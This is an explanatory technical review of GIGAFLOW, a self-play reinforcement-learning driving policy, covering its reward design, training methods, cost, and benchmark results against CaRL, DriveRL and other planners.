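Even the reckless driver has reason to avoid crashing. Suppose each driver is one goal away from finishing and can either take a risky gap now or wait ten seconds for a safe one, and suppose that a crash also forfeits the goal. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting reduces the goal's value from 1 to about 0.967. Taking the gap with crash probability *p* is worth (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p* to the cautious driver and 1 − 2.1*p* to the reckless one. The cautious driver should therefore go if the risk is below about 0.7%. The reckless driver should accept more than twice that risk, up to about 1.6%, but wait if the risk is higher.

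Other terms vary far more. Ten seconds of driving the wrong way at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of about 2.75 with the highest lane-direction weights and 0.0025 with the lowest. The low end of this range produces the occasional car that drives against traffic.

The reward does not penalize speeding as such. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt much of GIGAFLOW's world and added a penalty for exceeding the lane's speed limit by more than 2 m/s. GIGAFLOW's treatment of stop signs is less clear. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running them, but their definition of the stop-line term covers only red lights. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and were unsure which version to follow.

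Sisask and colleagues also found a loophole in their red-light penalty. Their stop lines covered only the lanes entering a junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. These cases made up about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. As far as they could tell, GIGAFLOW handles traffic lights in much the same way, yet it ran very few red lights in tests, and they did not explain the difference.

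### Red lights and impatience

Discounting is a particular problem at traffic lights, because waiting reduces the value of all the driver's later rewards. If a driver expects 3 points of future reward, a ten-second wait reduces their value by about 0.1 point and a two-minute wait by almost exactly 1 point. The penalty for running the light is at most 1 point, so even a driver with the highest red-light weight would have little reason to wait two minutes.

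Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoid this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. In the same example, only a driver with a red-light weight below about 0.1 would then gain by running the light. The time penalty also stops while a car stands still.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the trained drivers wait at red lights in the tests that last much longer than those in training, and attributes this to the drivers being reactive. Because they have no memory, a light that has been red for a minute looks the same to them as one that has been red for a second, so they keep waiting as they learned to in training.

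The traffic lights are deliberately unreliable. The simulator gives each light its own random timings, without coordinating the lights at a junction. It removes 20% of individual lights and 20% of whole groups, switches off all lights in 20% of episodes, and leaves 5% of the rest permanently green. If these draws are independent, a given light works normally only about 49% of the time. Drivers therefore often practice at junctions where lights are missing or wrong, and a green light doesn't guarantee that crossing traffic has a red one.

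### One network, many kinds of driver

At the start of each episode, GIGAFLOW randomly draws ten of the numbers in the reward table for each road user, which is called reward randomization. The network also receives its own car's weights as input, which is called reward conditioning.

Randomizing the weights produces different kinds of driver only because the network receives its weights as input. It can then learn that *a* = 3 calls for a wide margin and *a* = 0.1 for a narrower one. Without that input, it could only learn one way of driving that did well on average across the weights, as if every driver had a collision weight of about 1.5. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method so that one policy can supply both cautious and aggressive drivers.

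A driver does not receive its neighbours' weights, though the same network controls them. In effect, driver *i* has to choose the action that does best on average over everything its neighbours might care about:

$$\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(a_i;\,c_i,\,c_{-i},\,g_{-i})\ \big|\ o_i,\,c_i\,\big]$$

Here *Q* is the expected return, $o_i$ is what the driver observes, $c_i$ are its own weights, and $c_{-i}$ and $g_{-i}$ are the hidden weights and goals of the others. Because the others' weights are hidden, a driver can judge what kind of drivers they are only from their visible behaviour. If every driver had the same known weights, each could predict its neighbours fairly well from what it would do in their place.

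This does not protect a driver against every kind of stranger. In the earlier example of two cars at a merge, if most drivers follow the rule that the leading car goes, but a share ε go even when they are behind, the same payoffs mean that the leader should still go as long as ε is below 2/13, or about 15%. In GIGAFLOW, one driver in 30 has a collision weight below 0.1. Even if all of these broke the rule, the leader would still do better by going (1.6 points against 0.03), and would crash into one driver in 30 unless it learned to recognize them in time. It does better still if it notices when the car behind is coming too fast to yield, and gives way only then. This incentive makes a driver attentive, but does not guarantee that it can handle the worst partner it might meet.

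Sisask and colleagues checked whether drivers with different weights behave differently. In their version, the collision weight ranged from 0 to 1. At least one car with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with the roughly 19% expected if crashes struck pairs of cars at random. Pairs in which both cars had such low weights made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. For leaving the road, the weight made no visible difference above 0.25. If something similar holds in GIGAFLOW, much of the range in the table produces nearly identical driving.

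Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested variety by drawing 200 random sets of weights and having the policy drive nuPlan scenes with each set. They grouped similar trajectories and looked for the weight that best predicted the group, then fixed that weight and repeated the search. The preferred position in the lane was the best predictor, followed by the goal radius and the weights for lane-centring, comfort and lane direction. The collision weight was not among the top six. Most of the visible variety was therefore in lane position, lane changes and the shape of turns. This may partly reflect the test, since a driver's attitude to crashing is rarely visible in a short, ordinary scene.

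Conditioning also allows a policy that learned in chaotic traffic to drive conservatively in a test. The tester sets the reward weights to those of a careful driver, without retraining the network. For their long safety runs, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car the maximum weights on the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights.

### Erratic drivers

Reward randomization produces drivers with unusual priorities, but they still pay attention and act deliberately. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also impaired some of the cars, because they wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without the cooperation of others. Up to 5% of cars occasionally receive no information about other vehicles, like inattentive drivers or drivers with a blind spot. Up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments and then carry on. In a world with 150 road users, this can mean seven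 cars with the first impairment and 15 with the second.

Between these lapses, the normal policy controls the impaired cars. Nothing in their input marks them as impaired, so they drive like the other cars until the next lapse begins, and nearby cars get no warning.

The training data leave out these cars' own experience, probably because it would teach the policy the wrong lessons. A car that crashes because it received no information about the traffic would appear to have crashed on an empty road, and a policy that learned from this could become too cautious on empty roads. The policy also doesn't choose the sudden braking, so PPO should not adjust the policy based on the results. The policy still learns from the other cars' encounters with the impaired ones.

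The method has no adversary by the usual definition, because no car gains reward when another fails. The impaired cars also disrupt traffic at random times, regardless of whether another driver is vulnerable. Suppose a driver follows too closely for two seconds of a six-minute drive, and the car in front brakes at three random moments. The chance that it brakes during those two seconds is about 1.7%. An adversary in the front car would learn to brake during those two seconds every time.

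GIGAFLOW simulates so much traffic that untargeted disturbances still produce rare situations often. Its worlds hold about 2.9 million road users at once, so if a tenth of them brake at random, a coincidence with a 1.7% chance happens nearly 5,000 times in one set of episodes. Random disturbances are much less effective at finding failures that take several well-timed moves, because three such coincidences in a row would happen only about once in the same set. Random braking also doesn't adapt as the driver improves, as an adversary would.

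So "no explicit adversary" is accurate, but the claim that robust driving emerges "entirely from self-play" is somewhat overstated. Engineers scripted no particular scene, but they added some of the difficulty by hand, choosing these impairments because they knew which failures they wanted the driver to survive.

### Learning only from surprises

A competent policy learns almost nothing from routine driving, but PPO would use as much computation on each routine step as on a near miss. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard the routine steps before each update, a method they call advantage filtering.

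The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic had predicted. They use a standard estimate of it:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

Here *V* is the critic's prediction and δ is the surprise in a single step, meaning the reward received plus the change in the prediction. The factor λ, which is 0.95, gives later surprises less weight. Each round of training then goes as follows:

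1. All the drivers act for 128 steps, and the simulator stores the results.
2. The program calculates the advantage of every step and finds the largest in the batch, ignoring signs.
3. It updates a running average of this maximum, giving the new value a weight of 25% and the old average 75%.
4. It sets the threshold at 1% of the running average.
5. It discards every step whose advantage is smaller than the threshold, again ignoring signs.
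6. PPO updates the networks using the steps that remain.

For example, suppose the running average is 4 and the largest advantage in the new batch is 6. The average becomes 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5, and the threshold becomes 0.045. The filter discards data from a car cruising with an advantage of 0.003, but keeps data from a car that braked late and lost half a point of expected return, or one that unexpectedly found a quicker way through. Because the threshold scales with the advantages, nobody has to retune it during training.

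The filter discards about 80% of steps over the whole run and more than 90% early on. It raises throughput from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second, a factor of 2.3. The speedup is less than fivefold because the simulator still has to generate all the steps, including those the filter discards. If update time is proportional to the data kept, these figures imply that updates took about 70% of the time without the filter and about 30% with it.

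Yin and colleagues have since copied the 1% rule, and Wu and colleagues sample stretches of driving with large advantages more often. Outside driving, Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for an online strategy game only on the steps with the largest advantages, which halved the computation in each training round (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had suggested that filtering might also help to train language models, where learning from data can take more computation than producing it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes methods of this kind, including CPPO, which discards whole answers with near-zero advantage instead of single steps as in GIGAFLOW.

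### Finding the simulator's own mistakes

A filter that keeps events the critic predicted poorly also keeps simulator errors, because the critic predicts a crash caused by a bug as poorly as a real one. This hardly matters early in training, when the drivers crash often. Once real crashes become very rare, even an extremely rare bug can cause most of the remaining crashes.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies to a high standard, watched videos of the remaining incidents and separated driving errors from simulator errors. Many cars recorded as leaving the road had only touched a gap between two neighbouring lanes. These gaps, sometimes less than a millimetre wide, came from rounding errors in the map files. During training, the simulator now treats any point within 15 cm of the road surface as on the road.

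To find such faults sooner, the team built tools to record and replay rare events, and a stripped-down, single-car version that trains in under 20 minutes. They kept retraining policies in these small versions to catch new bugs. Each round of fixes improved both training and later test scores. Anyone reproducing the results from the published description would have to repeat much of this work, because the reward table and network design do not include it.

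### Scale, time and cost

The full run covers a trillion steps, counting each road user's steps separately. At 0.3 seconds a step, that is about 9,500 years of driving. The total distance is 1.6 billion km, an average of only 19 km/h, so the cars evidently spend much of their time turning, queuing or waiting.

The run takes just under ten days on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about 1,900 GPU-hours. By comparison, Sisask and colleagues trained each of their two policies for 8 to 10 days on a single newer GPU and collected 57 years of driving for one and 630 for the other.

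Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW as 360,000 times faster than real time, a figure that combines the driving of all road users. About 2.9 million of them are simulated at once, so each moves at only about an eighth of real speed, and a single world covers roughly 29 hours of simulated traffic in the whole ten days. The speed comes from running many worlds in parallel, which is practical because all road users share one network and the GPUs can calculate their actions in large batches. To save memory, the system stores only the state of each world and reconstructs most of the drivers' observations when it needs them for an update.

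At public cloud prices, a million kilometres cost less than $5, so the whole run would cost at most about $8,000. This excludes the many earlier runs that the team used to find bugs. It also excludes an automated search, run on a simplified version with a single map, that helped them choose settings such as the 0.3-second step.

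## GIGAFLOW's results among traffic it had never met

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one GIGAFLOW policy, without further training, in nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax, where other software controls the traffic. They also had the policy control the traffic to obtain a WOSAC realism score.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best other system in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Val14 scenes, reactive traffic) | 93.8 | 92.2 (trajectory search guided by a neural network) |
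| CARLA, public testing routes | 93 | 90 (rule-based expert) |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 (the same expert) |
| CARLA, longest6 routes | 92 | 83 (the same expert) |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 (behavioural cloning) |
| WOSAC realism, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.619 | 0.659 (trained on human recordings) |

These tests mainly evaluate decisions about where to drive, because the driver receives the positions of other road users instead of camera images. In CARLA, both the GIGAFLOW driver and the rule-based expert receive the exact position of every road user and a perfect map. In nuPlan and Waymax, the positions come from automatic labelling of real sensor recordings, so they contain mistakes. A traffic light may be wrong or missing, and an obstacle may appear only at the last moment. The GIGAFLOW driver coped with these errors although its training had included only simple forms of noise.

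### nuPlan

The servers for nuPlan's official ranking were no longer available, so the team used Val14, a public set of 1,118 recorded scenes balanced across 14 common kinds of situation.

nuPlan expects a planned trajectory, while a GIGAFLOW policy outputs one action at a time. At each step the team therefore ran a small simulation of the scene for 0.3 seconds, with the policy driving everyone in it, and submitted the path that the tested car took. This means the driver plans as if the others drove like itself, but over so short a time that the assumption can hardly matter.

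GIGAFLOW scored 1.6 points higher than the next system, Diffusion-ES, a lead far larger than the spread of 0.11 that the team reports for GIGAFLOW's own score. Most of the lead came from better progress (93.6 against 91.2) and comfort (96.4 against 93.4). With nuPlan's weights, the extra progress is worth 2.4 × 5/16 = 0.75 points and the extra comfort 3 × 2/16, or nearly 0.4, for a total of about 1.1. GIGAFLOW also had slightly fewer at-fault collisions, scoring 98.4 against 97.7 on that component, and the two systems tied at 93.8 on time to collision.

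Long-established methods already score close to the top of nuPlan when they receive accurate positions. Plain IDM gets 77, but PDM-Closed, a planner without any neural network, gets 92.1. It extends IDM by proposing several trajectories, simulating each one and choosing the best. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed makes this choice with a copy of the benchmark's own metric. The same paper tested a textbook lattice planner, which lays out a grid of possible trajectories along the route and takes the one with the lowest cost, using costs that do not copy the metric. It scored 90.0 on the Val14 scenes with replayed traffic, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW also scored above 90, but its designers built nothing for nuPlan and did not use nuPlan's roads or recordings.

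### CARLA

In CARLA, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their policy with a rule-based driver from 2023 that was built to teach a camera-based system. They knew of no published scores higher than this driver's. They ran it themselves in the same set-up as their policy and averaged three runs of each, because CARLA's traffic is quite random. They also removed pedestrians from the scene once hit, to fix a bug that could register false collisions afterwards. CARLA's own autopilot scored only 29, 9 and 7 on the three sets of routes.

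The nine-point lead on longest6 is the most convincing of the three. The spread between runs was only 2 points for GIGAFLOW and 1 for the expert. The expert also scored slightly higher in this rerun than in its designers' own test (83 against 81), so the setup does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage. The lead on the LAV routes is much less certain, because the expert's average of 92 had a spread of 9 and its designers had reported 94.

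The two drivers also failed in different ways. On longest6, the GIGAFLOW driver hit other vehicles less than half as often as the expert (0.08 against 0.20 times per kilometre), and it never became permanently blocked, while the expert did 0.06 times per kilometre. But it left the road 0.24 times per kilometre, and the expert never did. On the public testing routes, the two hit vehicles about equally often, and GIGAFLOW's off-road rate rose to 0.64 per kilometre. The expert follows the lane by construction, while the GIGAFLOW driver learned to stay on the road only through a penalty for leaving it.

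The test was zero-shot for the traffic and staged events, but probably not for the roads. GIGAFLOW's eight training towns come from CARLA, so the driver had probably practised on stretched and mirrored versions of the roads in this test. The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar roads, since it had never driven on a map of a real city.

### Waymax and a score made for the occasion

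For Waymax the team ran all 44,097 scenes of Waymo's validation set, each eight seconds long. The driver collided in 0.43% of them and left the road in 0.43%. The formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues print for their own overall score is

$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{\sum_s d_s}{\sum_s d_s^{\text{human}}},\,1\right)\times\left(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s \mathbb{1}^{\text{collision}}_s\,\mathbb{1}^{\text{off-road}}_s\right)$$

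where *S* is the set of scenes, *d* is the distance driven in a scene and each indicator is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The driver covered 106.8% of the distance that people had driven, so the first factor is capped at 1, and only the second one matters.

The product of the two indicators is 1 only if the car both collided and left the road in the same scene. This must be a slip in the formula. If it were right, the score would be close to 100, because few scenes contain both events. Counting scenes with either event gives nearly the published figure:

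$$100 - 0.43 - 0.43 = 99.14$$

The published 99.16 is slightly higher, which fits if a handful of scenes had both events and counted only once.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had no scene-by-scene results for the other systems, so they subtracted each system's collision and off-road rates from 100 and assumed full progress. The best of these systems, a policy trained by behavioural cloning, collided in 4.59% of scenes and left the road in 1.11%, which gives 94.3. Its score would be 95.4 if every off-road scene had also contained a collision, so 94.3 is not quite the upper limit they present it as. GIGAFLOW leads by more than 3.7 points either way.

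The margin is large, but the baselines are fairly weak. The makers of Waymax published them with the simulator, and nobody had tuned them heavily. The recorded human trajectories score 99.07 by the same method, slightly less than GIGAFLOW. That doesn't show that the policy drives more safely than people, because a replayed trajectory cannot respond to anything, and because many of the remaining failures have little to do with driving.

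The policy also received a hint from the recordings. It needs a destination, so the team gave it the recorded driver's position at the end of the scene, followed by two more points 50 and 100 metres further on. A navigation system would give similar guidance, but not the exact spot a competent driver had reached eight seconds later.

### Who was at fault

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. They concluded that the driver could fairly be blamed for very few of them.

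| Test | Collisions | Cause, in the team's judgement | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenes | Faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car | 9 |
| | | Replayed pedestrians walking into the car while it stood still or tried to avoid them | 4 |
| | | Other road users breaking traffic-light rules | 2 |
| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenes | Unavoidable behaviour of IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car | 104 |
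| | | Scenes that begin with a collision, usually with a pedestrian | 78 |
| | | Avoidable, and the driver's fault | 5 |

They found contributing causes even in the five avoidable cases. In one, the driver was trying to escape an IDM car approaching fast from behind.

Some of these judgements are hard to dispute. In 78 scenes, or 0.18% of the Waymax set, the car overlaps a pedestrian before the scene starts, so its driving did not cause the collision. It is also plausible that IDM cars cause many collisions, since IDM does not respond to anything that comes from the side.

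Other cases depend on what one expects of a driver. If another car runs a red light, its driver is at fault, but a careful person sometimes avoids that crash by looking. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver whose safety does not depend on others behaving well. By that standard, "not at fault" is too lenient a test, and a collision should be judged by whether any manoeuvre could have prevented it.

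The people who built the driver also judged its collisions. They do not describe any independent raters or any check of whether two people would classify the same video the same way. They released videos of all the infractions, so others can review them. nuPlan's automatic rule is stricter and deducted about 1.6% for at-fault collisions.

On the same 1,118 scenes, Wu and colleagues' later TerraZero policy scored 99.02 on the at-fault component, which corresponds to about 11 collisions if each counts in full. This is consistent with about nine collisions being unavoidable for any driver, but it also suggests that a better driver might have prevented a few of the others that the GIGAFLOW team excused. The comparison is approximate because IDM traffic develops differently around each driver.

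The team also did not examine the collisions of PDM-Closed and the cloned policy in the same way. Both started in the same faulty scenes, so some of their collisions were presumably also unavoidable. The analysis can therefore show how close GIGAFLOW came to the highest achievable score on these tests, but not that its lead was larger than the difference in scores.

The explanation for CARLA is less complete, covering 69% of infractions. The team attributes 33% of all infractions to gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The breakdown for Waymax covers only collisions, but the car also left the road in about 190 scenes, which lowered its score just as much.

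The policy had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 short scenes totaling 98 hours, or about one for every 20 hours of driving. Ordinary drivers go years without a crash, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because simulated contacts include touches too light for anyone to report, and recorded scenes may contain more interaction than average driving. Still, 98 hours of driving is too little to establish that a policy is as safe as a person. The team's figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from a separate simulation in which the policy drove only among copies of itself.

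### How human the driving looked

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* calls the driving "naturalistic", and the main numerical support for this is a WOSAC realism score of 0.619. Recorded human traffic scores 0.722 and traffic that never moves scores 0.501, so GIGAFLOW covers a little over half of the gap between them. It outscored five of the ten learned systems in the comparison. That is impressive for a policy that had never used a human trajectory, but the component scores are more informative than the total.

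| Component | Recorded people | GIGAFLOW | Parked traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Acceleration | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Turning speed | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Distance to other objects | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Collisions | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Time to collision | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
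| Leaving the road | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

GIGAFLOW does best on the collision component, where only one of the ten learned systems beat it. But parked traffic does equally well, because most recorded people did not collide and neither do parked cars. A high score on this component shows that the cars avoid each other, which the reward encouraged, but not that they do so the way people would.

GIGAFLOW is weakest on speed, where it scores 0.26, less than half the human value and lower than all ten learned systems. Its acceleration score is higher than those of nine of the ten. The cars therefore speed up and slow down believably, but they don't travel at the speeds people choose or keep the same distances from other road users. This is roughly what one would expect from the training, because the physics and the comfort penalty encourage smooth motion, but nothing in the reward reflects how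 fast people drive on a particular street or how much room they like to leave.

The Waymax results support the same conclusion. The GIGAFLOW driver was on average 5.87 metres from where the recorded person had been at the same moment, compared with 2.26 metres for the cloned policy, but it collided about a tenth as often. Several ways of driving through a scene can be equally good, so a gap of 5.87 metres isn't a mistake in itself. But a driver who expected the car to behave like the recorded person would often have been wrong about where it was.

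Part of the realism score also comes from preparation for the test. The policy drove the vehicles and bicycles, but pedestrians followed a script that kept them walking in a straight line and stopped them if they would hit a vehicle within half a second. The team also added tiny random shifts to all positions to imitate sensor noise in the recordings. This raised the score by about 0.02, a sixth of GIGAFLOW's lead over parked traffic, for reasons unrelated to how the cars drive.

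So "naturalistic" is fair if it means orderly, smooth and on the road, but there is little evidence for anything more. Wu and colleagues later raised the score to 0.632 with self-play on Waymo's real maps, using a policy that also controlled the pedestrians. The speed component of their score was still only 0.27, so training on more realistic roads evidently did not make the cars match human speeds.

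### CaRL and the case for a simple reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), like GIGAFLOW, appeared in early 2025 and used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve driving. It trained a policy for a single car, without self-play, and focused on the reward. Many earlier systems added up separate rewards for the right speed, position and heading, often taking the "right" values from a rule-based planner. One such policy earned a steady reward for standing still at red lights, so it learned to sometimes wait through a green light for the next red.

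CaRL uses one source of reward, the share of the route completed in each step:

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in step *t*. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward while the car commits a minor infraction, such as speeding. A serious infraction ends the episode. *T* is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. Since a route contains only 100 percentage points, the car gains nothing by waiting.

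A car that crashes then loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway loses the remaining 50 points plus 1, while one that crashes with two points left to earn loses only 3. GIGAFLOW's collision penalty, by contrast, doesn't depend on how far the car still has to go.

Jaeger and colleagues found that the simple reward needs large batches of experience. With 256 samples per update, the policy scored 21 in CARLA with the simple reward and 34 with the older, more detailed one. With 1,024 samples, it scored 38 with the simple reward and 2 with the detailed one, because training with the detailed reward got stuck on a policy that hardly drove. With 300 million samples and batches of 16,384, CaRL reached 64.

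A sum of rewards can still work at scale. GIGAFLOW's reward is also a sum, and it trained with batches of 256,000. But reaching goals and avoiding crashes dominate that sum, and no rule-based planner sets the car's target speed, so GIGAFLOW avoids much of what Jaeger and colleagues object to.

CaRL scored 90.6 in reactive traffic and 91.3 in replayed traffic on nuPlan's Val14 scenes. This was the best result among the purely learned planners in the CaRL paper's comparison, which did not include GIGAFLOW, but it was below PDM-Closed. CaRL trained on nuPlan itself with 500 million samples, about a two-thousandth of GIGAFLOW's experience. *DriveZero* lists CaRL at 93.12 in reactive traffic, well above the 90.6 in CaRL's own paper, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher score may be from a later version.

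CaRL's 64 in CARLA isn't directly comparable to GIGAFLOW's 92, because the two were tested on different versions of the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL on the longest6 routes, which they converted to the newer version. Traffic there drives two to three times as fast, up to 80 km/h, and each route contains between 5 and 21 staged emergencies. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored highest, with 73, but it has special rules for some kinds of emergency and is told in advance which kind is coming, information no real car could have. GIGAFLOW's published CARLA results all come from the older version, so they don't show how it would do among faster traffic.

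### The current standing on nuPlan

Two systems published in 2026 score higher than GIGAFLOW in reactive traffic on Val14.

| System | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL (2025) | Reinforcement learning for one car, on nuPlan | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | No learning, hand-written rules | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW (2025) | Self-play on synthetic towns | 93.8 |
| TerraZero (2026) | Self-play mixed with rule-based road users, on nuPlan maps | 94.19 |
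| DriveRL (2026) | Reinforcement learning for one car, in nuPlan scenes | 94.25 |
| DriveRL with search | The same policy, comparing 64 possible actions before each decision | 94.53 |

DriveRL is the driving policy in *DriveZero*, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi. Each of its training worlds starts from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. The other cars replay their recordings in half of these worlds and follow IDM in the rest. The policy starts from random behaviour and never imitates the recorded drivers, though its goals come from where they went. Its reward includes a penalty for collisions, a larger one for leaving the road, a bonus for reaching the goal, and the product of six scores for qualities such as comfort, speeding and time to collision. Several of these six scores are also part of nuPlan's score.

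Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. The published settings imply about 52 billion steps, which is about a twentieth of GIGAFLOW's one trillion, though both used a similar number of GPU-hours.

The version with search uses the critic again while driving. It samples alternative first actions from the policy, simulates each for one second, and adds the rewards to the critic's estimate of those that follow. It replaces the policy's preferred action only if another has a total higher by a fixed margin. Search added 0.28 points in reactive traffic on Val14.

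These leads are small. The 0.45 points between GIGAFLOW and plain DriveRL are equivalent to five of the 1,118 scenes scoring zero instead of full marks. DriveRL also trained in the same cities as the test, from the same kind of recordings and partly among the same kind of IDM traffic, and TerraZero trained on nuPlan's maps. GIGAFLOW had none of this. It no longer holds the record, but every system now above it in this table trained on nuPlan's roads.

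The systems differ more clearly on Test14-hard, a set of nuPlan scenes that are difficult for PDM-Closed. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score drops to 75.2, while DriveRL scores 89.2. DriveRL averages 93.0 over Val14, Test14-hard and a random set, each run with both replayed and reactive traffic. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a diffusion planner that generates whole trajectories by gradually refining random ones, averages 85.6 over the same six tests. GIGAFLOW has no published results on Test14-hard.

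DriveRL, which trained without other learning agents, scored slightly higher than GIGAFLOW on Val14, so a high score there is not evidence that self-play is necessary. *DriveZero* attributes the lack of benefit from self-play to the test itself, because a driver gains little from knowing how to negotiate with IDM traffic. That explanation is plausible, but it would also mean that GIGAFLOW's score doesn't show that self-play taught it to negotiate.

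A higher nuPlan score does not always mean better driving. In a smaller experiment, *DriveZero* added a reward for obeying red lights. The policy then ran a red light where the recorded driver had not in 2.03% of scenes, down from 3.88%. But its nuPlan score fell in all six tests, including by 1.84 points in reactive traffic on Val14. That drop is larger than GIGAFLOW's lead over Diffusion-ES and about four times DriveRL's lead over GIGAFLOW, so two policies could swap places in the ranking just because one obeys red lights more often. The DriveRL policy in the table was trained without this reward.

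*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found a similar conflict with smoothness. It compared two versions of the Plan-R1 planner on the Val14 scenes, one trained only by imitation and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. The second version scored higher and made more progress, but its sharpest jerks were stronger. Comfort carries only an eighth of the weight in nuPlan's average, so a planner can gain more from extra progress than it loses from a rougher ride.

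## What the robustness depends on and where it stops

A driver can be robust among copies of itself, among ordinary road users it has never met, or against an attacker that tries to cause a crash. Success in one setting does not guarantee success in another. A driver that is excellent among copies may crash when a stranger breaks a rule that all the copies follow, and even a driver that copes with every ordinary stranger may have a weakness that only an attacker would find. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the GIGAFLOW driver among copies and in benchmark traffic, but not against an attacker.

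### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the GIGAFLOW driver covers more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident is any collision or departure from the road. They measured this in a modified version of the training world, with the same policy driving every car.

| Setting | Training | Long safety run |
|---|---|---|
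| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Priorities | Random for each driver | All cautious |
| Vehicle movement | With random disturbances (dynamics noise) | Without them |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, some missing | CARLA's standard lights |
| Vehicle size as drivers perceive it | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Neighbours observed | 20 | Up to 40 |
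| Vehicle width | 0.8 to 3 m | 1.5 to 2.5 m |

Nearly all of these changes make driving easier. At 20 m/s, a car travels 6 metres between decisions in training but only 1.3 metres during the long run. The extra 10 cm makes drivers leave more room, and the minimum width rules out pedestrians and cyclists. The list of changes does not mention the impaired drivers from training. Cars that periodically receive no information about others would probably crash far more often than the cars in this run did, so the team presumably switched the impairments off.

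The result is still impressive. The cars averaged about 20 km/h, roughly the same as in training, so they did not avoid incidents by standing still. At that speed, 50 cars cover about 160 km in a ten-minute run, and the incident rate works out to about one in 18,000 runs. That makes the policy useful as a traffic simulator, which is how Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present this test. But all the cars learned the same habits, so each car's driving is adapted to how the others behave.

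For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, so GIGAFLOW's figure looks 3.6 times better. The two figures measure different things, and the differences work in both directions:

- People often don't report light contacts to the police, while the simulator counts every touch and every departure from the road. This makes the policy look worse.
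- The American figure includes motorways, where drivers cover long distances without meeting a junction. The simulated cars drove in towns. This also makes the policy look worse.
- People share the road with drunk, tired and distracted strangers, in all weathers, and cannot see through buildings. The simulated cars had exact positions for their neighbours, and all of those neighbours were careful. This makes the policy look better.

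Nobody has measured the combined size of these effects. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, 33 times the national rate. Because the two human rates differ so much, the ratio of 3.6 is weak evidence that the policy drives more safely than a person.

Safety figures are also hard to interpret without a measure of progress. *Argus* (2026) describes a self-play driver that averaged 105.9 km between infractions on CARLA's maps, compared with 11.6 km for an earlier one called Alberti. But it reached fewer goals per car (8.68 compared with 11.21), so some of its safety advantage probably came from caution.

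### Among ordinary strangers

The nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax results are the main evidence that the GIGAFLOW driver can handle traffic it did not train with. The team also staged some encounters with a scripted car that either kept a steady speed or did something unexpected. The driver changed lanes when the car cut into its lane, and went around the car when it stopped in the road. The team chose these examples to illustrate what the driver can do and reported no success rates for them.

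Other self-play drivers have had more trouble with unfamiliar drivers. Recorded cars hit the *Argus* driver from behind in 147 of 441 scenes. After it trained further in recorded traffic, this happened in only 13, and its average speed rose by 38%. *Argus* calls the rear-end collisions an artefact, because a recorded car cannot brake for a driver that is slower than the original one. That is a fair description, since most real drivers would have braked, but they would still have had to adapt to the slower driver.

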